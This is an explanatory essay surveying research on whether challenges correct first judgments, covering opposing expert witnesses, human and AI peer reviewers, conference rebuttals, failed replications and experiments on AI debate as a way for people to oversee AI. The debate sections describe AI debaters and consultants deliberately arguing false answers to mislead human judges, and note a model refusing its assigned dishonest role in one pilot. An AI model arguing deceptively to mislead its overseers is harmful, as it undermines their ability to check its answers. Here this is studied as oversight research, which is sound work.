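Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett tested the effect of a defence expert in *Battling to a Draw* (2021), an experiment with 1,716 American adults eligible for jury service. Participants considered a mock trial in which a prosecution expert had matched the defendant's fingerprint. Some also heard from a defence expert, who either explained in general terms how fingerprint comparison can go wrong, reported that the latent print was unsuitable for comparison after examining it, or compared the prints and excluded the defendant. All three kinds of testimony made the prosecution's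 evidence less persuasive to participants. The two based on a fresh examination of the print had the most effect, although that effect depended on whether a participant worried more about convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty.

Jurors listen to an opposing expert, and they respond more to a specific finding than to a general warning. But the experiment measured only whether the challenge persuaded them. To test whether a challenge helps jurors tell good evidence from bad, researchers have to vary the quality of the evidence and see whether the challenge makes jurors discount bad evidence more than good evidence.

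In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors recognise flawed research. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence called an expert whose research was either sound or flawed. For some jurors, the prosecution called an expert in reply, and in one version that expert explained what was wrong with the research. The reply made jurors more sceptical of the defence expert and more likely to convict, whether the research was sound or flawed. Even the expert who addressed the methods directly did not help jurors tell sound research from flawed.

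This opposing expert raised both the catch rate and the false reversal rate. Suppose that 5 of every 100 fingerprint matches presented to juries are false, and that an opposing expert leads jurors to reject an extra 20% of matches, whether or not they are correct. Of every 100 matches, jurors would reject one more false match and 19 more correct ones. If every rejected match decided the verdict, someone who accepted Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio would think this a bad trade.

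Cross-examination may work better than an opposing expert in some circumstances. *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (Austin and Kovera, 2015) reported that questions about a specific flaw helped mock jurors recognise it. A plausible explanation is that jurors often lack the knowledge to decide which of two opposing experts to trust, whereas a good cross-examiner can get an expert to admit what is missing. The experiments differed in too many ways to confirm this.

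Opposing experts are even harder to interpret because lawyers choose which ones testify. A defence lawyer whose expert confirms a match will usually not call that expert, and may try another. When a defence expert rejects a match, jurors therefore do not know how many others would have confirmed it. If no defence expert testifies, they cannot tell whether the lawyer found nobody to disagree or had no money to ask. In Mayfield's case, the judge appointed Moses, the expert the defence had picked, so the defence could not withhold his opinion when he wrongly confirmed the match.

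## Does peer review find errors, and do replies change reviewers' minds?

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it asks a few other researchers to review it. This process tests first judgments at three points. First, reviewers may notice that the authors' conclusion rests on a mistake. The authors can then reply to the reviews, and the reviewers decide whether to change their scores. After publication, other researchers may criticise the paper or fail to reproduce its result, and the rest of the field may or may not notice.

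Reviewers usually gain nothing if a paper fails, so peer review is more like a second examiner checking a fingerprint comparison than like adversarial scrutiny. Authors who reply to a bad review are fully adversarial, because they want to overturn the reviewer's judgment.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on two of the weaknesses on average. About 16% found none, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research on automated science.

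The trial mainly tested whether reviewers did better when they did not know who the authors were, or when they had to sign their reports. Neither change affected the number of weaknesses they found, but hiding the authors' names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers, with nine major and five minor errors in each. Reviewers had face-to-face training, a self-taught course or neither.

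| Paper | Serious errors planted | Average found | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 trial | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| *BMJ* trial, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| *BMJ* trial, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| *BMJ* trial, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Training made only a slight difference. Reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, most often and problems with the context of the study least often.

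These rates may understate reviewers' ability to find errors, because an editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper, and a reviewer who has found one may not list the rest. But Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection had found fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of the others. Many reviewers who did not recommend rejection had evidently missed the paper's worst flaw.

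Journals use several reviewers partly because each one misses most errors. If each caught 29% of errors independently, three would together catch 64%. In practice they would catch fewer, because some errors are easier to spot than others. Suppose a third of the errors are each noticed by 69% of reviewers, and the rest by only 9%. The average catch rate is still 29%, but three reviewers would together catch only about 49% of the errors.

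### AI models as error-checkers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, gave AI systems the same kind of test, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and some by deleting necessary information. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial review service, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system's review mentioned that some might be missing.

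In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine learning papers. Detailed instructions greatly improved some models' results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee's report, and 37% when given detailed instructions on what to check. GPT-5.5 found about 60% either way.

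The tests are too different to show that AI models now catch more than twice as many errors as human reviewers. The medical reviewers were writing ordinary reviews, decades ago, of papers with other kinds of mistake. Experimenters also choose how hard the planted errors are to find, and Litvak threw out a first set because the models found nearly all of them. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used errors that undermined a paper's central claims and required the model to point to the faulty passage. The best of five models, an earlier GPT-5, included the right passage in its top ten guesses only 39% of the time.

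A reviewer can also reach a high catch rate more easily by complaining about everything. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many of the comments about unplanted problems were right. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three older models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given. In a spot check, some of these reports were wrong and others were right but trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

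More careful systems raise fewer false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues put the false-positive rate below 10% for most of their reviewers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker in which one copy of GPT-5 looks for mistakes and a second tries to filter out false alarms. The researchers examined 316 of its flags and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker also found 60% of 90 planted errors.

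Bianchi and colleagues then ran the checker on 2,500 papers that leading AI conferences and a journal had reviewed and published. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. If 83% of those flags were right and the checker found 60% of all mistakes, the papers would actually average about 6.5 mistakes each. This estimate is rough because the 60% comes from planted mistakes, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and the 83% comes only from papers with at least one seemingly serious problem.

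Most of these mistakes were minor, such as a mislabelled equation, and reviewers would not reject a good paper over them. But the checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they were published. It flagged something in 99% of papers, so a flag alone can't be grounds for rejection, and someone still has to decide which flags matter.

AI and human reviewers also seem to notice different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups mostly commented on different paragraphs. At AAAI, a large AI conference that added an AI review to the human ones, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews as better at identifying technical errors. But 49% of them agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026).

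In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 review comments on papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged the AI reviewers competitive with the best human ones, but the AI reviewers' comments overlapped with each other far more than the humans' did. Adding a human to an AI reviewer may therefore help more than adding another AI.

### Two committees, one paper

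Conference reviewers look for errors in a paper and score how original and important it is. The conference then accepts the papers it ranks highest. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how much these first judgments depend on who makes them.

In 2021 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference picked 10% of submissions at random and gave each to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. A smaller experiment in 2014 had almost the same results, although the conference grew more than fivefold between the two.

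Many of the 23% of papers on which the committees disagreed probably had no correct verdict. When the organisers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews, the members answered that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way in 48% of cases, stood by their own decision in 45%, and thought that the other committee had been right in only 7%. A later analysis of the 2014 experiment attributed about half of the variation in reviewers' recommendations to subjective opinion. If every paper did have a correct verdict, disagreement on 23% would mean that the committees were wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average.

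In some of the disagreements, one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The committees were even less consistent about ethics. One flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate fish populations, suggests that about 170 papers deserved a flag and that each committee spotted roughly one in eight. This estimate relies on an overlap of just three papers and assumes that every flag was justified.

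### What authors' replies change

Many computer-science conferences let authors answer their reviews in a *rebuttal*, after which reviewers can revise their scores. An *area chair*, a senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews, then recommends whether to accept it. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, studied this process at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. ICLR publishes its reviews but overwrites the original scores, so the researchers saved a copy before the rebuttals began.

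| After the rebuttal | ICLR 2024 (26,878 scores) | ICLR 2025 (46,353 scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Score rose | 17% | 23% |
| Score fell | 1% | 1% |
| Score stayed the same | 81% | 75% |

Scores have changed less often at other conferences. According to *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023), about 10% of scores changed at NeurIPS in 2016 and 13% at ACL, a conference on language processing, in 2018. The changes at ACL probably affected the acceptance decisions for 6.6% of papers.

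The ICLR figures include many reviews that nobody contested. Authors replied to 73% of reviews in 2025, and about 30% of the scores in those reviews rose. Reviewers who joined the discussion raised their scores about 40% of the time. Some may have written back to say they had already decided to raise a score, so the higher rate does not show that getting a reviewer to answer makes a rise more likely.

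Scores were 13 to 17 times as likely to rise as to fall, partly because authors argue for higher scores and nobody has the job of arguing for lower ones. Criminal appeals that only the defendant can bring are similarly one-sided. But a conference has a limited number of places, so when one paper's score rises, another paper may lose its place. Kargaran and colleagues found that nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttal had dropped out of it afterwards, presumably often because other papers' scores had risen.

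That is a substantial effect for a procedure that leaves most scores unchanged. Still, it is less than half the effect of changing the committee, which replaced about 50% of the accepted papers at NeurIPS. The comparison is loose, since it compares rankings at one conference with decisions at another, but it suggests that which reviewers an author happens to get matters more than the author's reply.

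### Do first scores stick?

Authors often complain that reviewers ignore good replies. Reviewers may do this because of *anchoring*, the tendency to adjust an initial figure too little when new information arrives. Conference data can't show whether this happens, because a reviewer who doesn't change a score may have read a weak reply.

Liu and colleagues tested for anchoring in an experiment with 108 researchers who had or were studying for a PhD. Each reviewed the same invented paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products on shopping websites. The control group saw an animated chart in which the tool produced a large improvement. The other group saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the improvement was tiny. After this group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews.

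Without anchoring, the revised scores should match the control group's, and they nearly did. The average overall score rose from 5.5 to 5.9 out of ten, compared with 6.0 in the control group. The score for the paper's evidence rose from 1.9 to 2.4 out of four, the same as in the control group.

The trial was too small to be conclusive. The difference in overall scores has a margin of error of nearly 0.6 points, which is larger than the gap the frozen chart had created. The result for the evidence score is more convincing, because the chart affected that score more. The experiment also left out some reasons a real reviewer might resist changing a score. Nobody had told these participants that they were wrong, since the computer had caused the mistake, and they had no colleagues watching or author arguing with them.

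Even so, the trial shows why a low rate of change is poor evidence that reviewers are stubborn. Of the 54 people who saw the corrected chart, 39 left their overall score alone, yet the group's average ended up close to where it should have been. The correction was worth only about half a point on average, and reviewers could give only whole numbers. If conference reviewers are like these, many unchanged scores may be reasonable responses to replies that warranted only a small change. Others will come from reviewers who never engaged. At NeurIPS 2016, the reviewer took part in the discussion after the rebuttal for only 34% of reviews.

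### Correction or conformity?

Kargaran and colleagues found that the best predictor of a score change was the reviewer's initial score, followed by the average score from the paper's other reviewers. Reviewers who started with a low score were more likely to raise it, especially if the others had scored the paper higher. The content of the reply seemed to matter less. Replies that clarified a point with evidence were associated with more score increases, and vague defences with fewer. But replies that merely stated agreement or disagreement did almost as well as those with evidence, and all of these estimates were imprecise.

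The average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper also shrank by about 10%, and by more than 40% for the few papers that the conference chose for full talks.

It can be sensible for reviewers to move their scores towards those of their co-reviewers. Suppose three reviewers give a paper a 6 and the fourth gives it a 3. If all four are equally reliable, the best estimate of the paper's quality is the average, 5.25, so the fourth should move up even without reading the authors' reply.

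This reasoning works for matters of degree, such as how interesting a paper is, but it can fail badly for errors. If each of four reviewers has a 29% chance of noticing a given mistake, as in the *BMJ* trial, then more than half the time that anyone notices it, only one reviewer does. The reviewer with the lowest score may be the only one who has seen that the proof is wrong. If that reviewer raises the score towards the others' before anyone has answered the objection, the group loses its only warning about the error. The area chair then sees four similar scores and may take them for four independent opinions.

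Some evidence suggests that reviewers change their scores partly to conform with each other. Many of the score changes at ICLR came within an hour of the reviews' release, when reviewers could see each other's scores but authors had hardly had time to reply. In an earlier experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers. But a randomised trial at ICML, another machine-learning conference, found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions.

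The pattern of score changes also suggests that replies don't mainly work by correcting reviewers' mistakes about the science. ICLR reviewers give separate scores for aspects such as soundness, meaning whether the paper's claims have proper support. In 2025, only 12% of the reviewers who raised their overall rating also changed their soundness score. That share should be higher if replies were mainly correcting such mistakes. In the anchoring trial, where the correction was real, more people changed the score for evidence (22) than the overall score (15). Busy ICLR reviewers may simply update the score that matters most, but the pattern would also fit reviewers who are conforming or giving way to a persistent author.

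The NeurIPS experiment can be used to check whether the revised scores are more accurate. If replies and discussion moved scores towards a paper's real quality, the two committees' average scores should have become more alike, even though neither committee knew about the other. The correlation between them (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) was 0.575 before the replies and 0.586 at the end. This suggests that the process corrected little, although some authors put their effort into the copy of their paper with the better reviews, which would have pushed the two committees' scores apart. The result is not direct evidence of conformity, because reviewers who merely converge on each other leave their average unchanged.

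ICLR discarded the revised scores in its 2026 round. In November 2025 it learned of a software fault that had exposed reviewers' names, and someone circulated the details of more than 10,000 submissions. *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident* (2025) reports that outsiders then harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. Since anyone could have exploited the fault from the start of the discussion period, the organisers reset every review and score to its state before the rebuttal. They also gave each paper a new area chair, who read the original reviews and the discussion and judged how the discussion would have ended.

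In *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (2026), the organisers reported that reviewers' opinions were related to acceptance much as in previous years, and they took this as a sign that the approach had worked. This suggests the overall standard held, but it doesn't show that the same papers were accepted as would have been otherwise. At NeurIPS, two committees had nearly identical acceptance rates, but only half of the papers they accepted were the same.

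### Criticism after publication

Another researcher can still expose a mistake that survives review, either by publishing a rebuttal or by repeating the study and getting a different result. Researchers usually measure the effect of such a challenge by counting how often later papers cite the original.

Banobi, Branch and Hilborn (2011), in *Do Rebuttals Affect Future Science?*, followed seven prominent papers that had drawn published rebuttals. Other researchers cited the originals 17 times as often as the rebuttals, and the originals' yearly citations did not fall after the rebuttals appeared. In the few papers that cited a rebuttal, the average view of the original was neutral. The rebuttals may have persuaded the researchers who cited them, or those researchers may have already doubted the original and looked for a rebuttal.

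A published critic can be wrong, so a field may be right to ignore some rebuttals. Failed replications are a better test of whether a field corrects itself, because they add new data. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, examined 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate in a large project published in 2015. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced later citations by only 5% to 9%, which was not distinguishable from no effect. Fewer than 3% of articles that cited the original study also cited the attempt to replicate it.

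Citations are an imperfect measure of belief because people also cite work to criticise it, but criticism does not seem to explain many of the citations here. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones*, looked at replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals. After a replication failed, only 12% of papers citing the original finding acknowledged the failure. Some researchers may have kept citing a result out of habit after they stopped believing it, but their readers would not have known.

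Xi and colleagues cite research showing that flawed papers can keep influencing later work even after a journal has corrected or retracted them. This is probably partly because nobody has to rule on a published criticism. An appeals court must answer the appellant and an area chair must decide on the paper, but scientists have no duty to check whether anyone has challenged a finding before they cite it.

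## Do human judges correct their errors after an AI debate?

Scientists can ignore a published criticism, but the judge of an AI debate has to read both sides and choose one. Carro and colleagues asked judges the same question before and after such a debate. The judges corrected about a third of their wrong answers and abandoned about a sixth of their right ones. They had formed their first opinions themselves, on subjects they knew little about. But people who have already seen the answer of an AI that is usually right seem to find its mistakes harder to notice.

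### Why a hidden text makes debate look stronger

In the first experiments, two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges hard reading-comprehension questions without full access to the text, and one or two turns of argument did not make the judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues got a better result by letting debaters read a short story that the judge could not see and show the judge extracts from it. Judges then did better with debate than with consultancy, in which they heard only one expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the errors in the consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate also beat consultancy when AI models did the arguing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate,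 whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

Hiding the story from the judge helps debate in two ways. The judge knows nothing about the story at first, so almost any true fact is useful. Quotations that the judge knows to be genuine are also evidence that a liar cannot invent, so the honest debater may win just by finding the right sentence. An overseer of advanced AI will often have a different problem. They may, for example, be able to read every line of a computer program and still not understand what it does.

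In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, Rein (2024) tried to reproduce that problem. Five people who could not program saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. They could search the web but mostly relied on what the AI models told them. Over two pilots, they were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the findings as mostly negative, but Rein had not counted them against debate, because the models lied too badly for the test to be valid. One consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. A debater admitted that its own answer was implausible, and Claude 3 Opus, the model in the second pilot, refused to argue for a false answer if the instructions hinted at deception. An experiment can show that an opponent protects the judge only if the liar could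 fool the judge when unopposed. The difference between 16 and 19 could also easily be due to chance.

### Counting the minds that changed

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions about ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic flight. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited English-speaking members of the public online as judges and told them not to look anything up. About 690 people took part, and the researchers kept 507 responses after excluding people who failed an attention check or rushed.

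One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them, and the false one was that it had paid for research and then lost interest. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent, which also had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

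Three groups of judges answered the same question before and after a debate. Two of these groups then discussed it, one with other people and one with two AI models. A fourth group questioned a consultant instead of reading a debate. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report, and cover each group's answers before any discussion.

| What the judges saw | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
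|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 of 61 (34%) | 7 of 66 (11%) |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 of 52 (35%) | 14 of 53 (26%) |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

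The last two columns show the catch rate and the false reversal rate, treating the judge's own first answer as the first judgment. Judges were about twice as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. They must have learned something from the arguments, because if the debate had merely prompted them to guess again, they would have given up right and wrong answers equally often.

The headline result, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from the first group alone and probably overstates the effect. Across all three debate groups, the gain was about 10 percentage points instead of 16. Judges corrected their wrong answers at almost the same rate in each group. Those in the third group gave up far more right answers than the others, for no obvious reason, though groups this small can differ by chance.

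Judges corrected a larger share of their mistakes after consultancy than after debate, but consultancy also led them to abandon 44% of their right answers. A judge who always believed the consultant would have corrected half the wrong answers and abandoned half the right ones, because the consultant was right half the time. The real judges came close to this, although they could ask questions. Consultancy changed 43% of answers and debate changed 25%, so consultancy would seem the more effective form of scrutiny if we compared only overturn rates.

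The evidence that debate corrects judges' errors is stronger than the evidence that it works better than consultancy. After a debate, 58.6% of judges were right, compared with 48.8% after a consultancy. The consultancy group had only 80 people, so chance could explain that gap.

Debate would not help every judge. With a catch rate of 35% and a false reversal rate of 16%, it reduces errors only if more than about 31% of first answers are wrong. Judges who were right 80% of the time at first and changed their minds at these rates would end up right 74% of the time. The experiment did not include people who know the subject well, who would presumably give up fewer right answers than people who are half guessing.

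Carro and colleagues also asked a fifth group, of 89 people, one question before the debate and a related one afterwards. For example, someone convinced by a debate that supersonic airliners existed should do better on a question about a 2000 accident involving one. The group was right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% afterwards. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the result is too imprecise to distinguish from guessing.

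The experiment may have been easier for the honest debater than a real case would be. The dishonest debater had to defend both a sweeping falsehood and a specific one, whereas a skilled liar would concede whatever the judge could easily check. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert verified them. One of the supposedly true beliefs, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is debatable.

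### Confident judges, votes and discussions

A judge's confidence may help an overseer decide which verdicts to trust. People who judged debates gave the right final answer 61.3% of the time. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. Raising the cutoff to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 27.6% of the answers. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and examine the rest more closely, but about one in four of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

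Judges' confidence was less informative after a consultancy, in which they heard a persuasive speaker with no opponent. Their confidence rose by 16 points, from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly. In the debate-only group, confidence rose by 10 points.

Combining several judges' votes also helped. The researchers grouped judges who had read the same debate into hypothetical panels of three and took each panel's majority view. These majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Voting works because a majority magnifies a small advantage. If three people are each right 58% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 62% of the time. When most judges are wrong, voting lowers accuracy further, so it is useful only if the debate has first brought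 individual accuracy above 50%.

Discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. Among people who discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. Six of them corrected a mistake and seven abandoned a right answer, yet average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the question with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On this evidence, an overseer with three judges should collect their votes separately, since discussion may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

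### Judges who start with a false belief

Irving and colleagues worried that a debater could win by repeating what the judge already believed. To test this, Carro and colleagues first asked each judge a general question about the subject, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Of the 324 judges in the three debate groups, 143 chose the false general statement.

| General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
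|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 181 | 65% | 70% | 24 of 64 (38%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |
| False | 143 | 28% | 44% | 34 of 103 (33%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |

The judges with a false belief improved more, mostly because they had more mistakes to correct. Carro and colleagues concluded that debate benefits these judges more, but both groups corrected about the same share of their mistakes. The groups differed more in how often they abandoned right answers. Someone who doubted that supersonic aircraft existed but had guessed the right answer about American policy was more easily talked out of it. Only 40 people were in that position, so this result is only suggestive.

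Judges who started with a false belief still sided with the dishonest debater 56% of the time after the debate. An overseer therefore needs to know what its judges believe beforehand, as well as how accurate they are on average.

The judges in this experiment did not start with strong beliefs, because the researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects. Average initial confidence in the debate-only group was 58 out of 100. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead chose COVID-19 and climate change, on which people hold strong views, and recruited judges with mainstream and sceptical opinions. On the COVID-19 claims, judges' accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after a consultancy.

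Debate can therefore help people judge a subject many of them have already made up their minds about. The gain is smaller than in Carro and colleagues' debate-only group, but those judges started with a lower score and had more room to improve. In both experiments, the honest debater defended facts that scientists had already established and published, but an overseer may need help most with questions no one has published on.

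### The same debates with AI judges

If people can judge debates, AI models might be able to do it for them at lower cost. Carro and colleagues had eight models, five of them from leading companies, judge the debates, and collected more than 75,000 decisions across all their tests. The models could usually answer correctly before seeing a debate, so the researchers repeated the tests with instructions that gave each judge a true or a false belief about the general subject.

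| AI judge | Own knowledge: before → after debate | Assigned beliefs: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |

The results are more varied than the paper's title, which says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate. GPT-5.2 clearly improved when it relied on its own knowledge, as did GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro when they had assigned beliefs. The three small open models got worse when they relied on their own knowledge. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below chance.

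The contrast with people comes partly from the judges' different initial accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 switched away from about 10% of its right answers after a debate, no more than people in the debate-only group did. But it started with far more right answers, so its accuracy fell. With the human catch rate of 35% and false reversal rate of 16%, a judge that started at 85% accuracy would fall to about 77%, slightly below Claude's score.

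The assigned beliefs give a better comparison, because they made the AI judges start out wrong as often as people did. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected only about 8% of its wrong answers when it had a false belief, compared with 33% for people. Debate made its answers more extreme, as judges with a true belief became slightly more accurate and judges with a false one became less accurate. Consultancy instead pulled both groups towards whatever the single consultant argued. Perhaps a judge who hears both sides can always find an argument for the view it already holds. But the model may have kept some of its wrong answers because it was following instructions, which were to adopt a perspective but revise it for good reasons.

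AI judges on panels sometimes gave in to the majority, much as conference reviewers do. In three-member panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in being right gave in 25.8% of the time, and a judge who was alone in being wrong gave in 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. Panels of different models did better, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member ones from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the judges on those panels had also been given different personal backgrounds, the researchers could not tell whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds had helped.

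### Checking an answer the AI has already given

In the experiments so far, the first judgment was the judge's own opinion, but in ordinary use it is the AI's answer. The person checking that answer usually knows that the AI is right most of the time.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people in that position. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was. They then saw the answer of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). The freelancers revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

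The freelancers were right 74% of the time, although all of them together had spent about 1,700 hours on research. Half also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4 to help people check its answer, and they did no better, at 73%. Experts who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions would have led a non-expert towards the truth.

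Research also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. When they found nothing that contradicted an answer, many took that as confirmation. One wrote that they had no choice but to lean towards the AI's answer, because "more often than not, AI is correct". Someone who knows no surgery can reasonably start from that assumption, but it is a mistake to count it again as a result of the research.

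However, the freelancers' confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so the research gave them some useful information. The 74% score is not enough to determine how much. A group that overturned 2% of GPT-4's answers at random would have scored 74%, and so would a group that caught 26% of its mistakes but rejected 10% of its correct answers.

Recchia and colleagues had tried a very short debate in an earlier experiment, though not with these freelancers. In that experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with an AI model. Half of them first read one argument for each possible answer, in effect a debate with a single turn. That half was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted and 75% for the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, reports that reading both arguments improved accuracy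 on the questions the model had got wrong. If the whole four-point difference between the two groups came from those questions, the catch rate rose by about 16 points. However, the four-point difference was too small for the researchers to claim an overall advantage.

This weak result does not contradict Carro and colleagues' finding. A debater with one turn cannot answer its opponent, and the theory of debate depends on such answers. The tasks also differed. Carro and colleagues' judges saw two statements and had no reason to think one was more likely to be true, but Recchia and colleagues' participants knew the AI was usually right, which gave them good reason to doubt any argument against it. Knowing the first answer probably affected them much as it affected the law students in Edwards's experiment, who leaned towards whichever side had already won.

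### Is debate better than trusting the AI?

If an AI is right 75% of the time, a person who always accepts its answer is also right 75% of the time, with no effort. Recchia and colleagues argue that any oversight method should have to beat this deference. They said they knew of no published experiment in which a method had done so with human judges and a leading AI model.

Consultancy cannot show whether debate passes that test, because half of the consultant's answers are deliberately wrong, so a judge who always trusts the consultant scores only 50%. This split lets researchers measure the catch rate and the false reversal rate equally well. But the rates may differ in real use, because people who know that an AI is usually right will challenge it less often.

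Scrutinizing an AI's answers is better than deferring to it only if the scrutiny corrects more mistakes than it creates. When the AI is right half the time, people only have to overturn a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. When it is right 75% of the time, the share of wrong answers they overturn has to be more than three times the share of right ones, and at 95% more than nineteen times. If people overturned an AI's answers at the same rates as Carro and colleagues' judges overturned their own, they would do better than deferring only if the AI were right less than about 69% of the time.

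The people who judged the debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment would almost certainly have been right far more often if they had simply accepted an answer from one of the stronger AI models. Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 85% of the questions correctly without any debate, and some of the other models did better, while the judges were right 59% of the time. The researchers did not test this, because they wanted to know whether debate could correct a mistaken judge, not whether it was the best way to get an answer.

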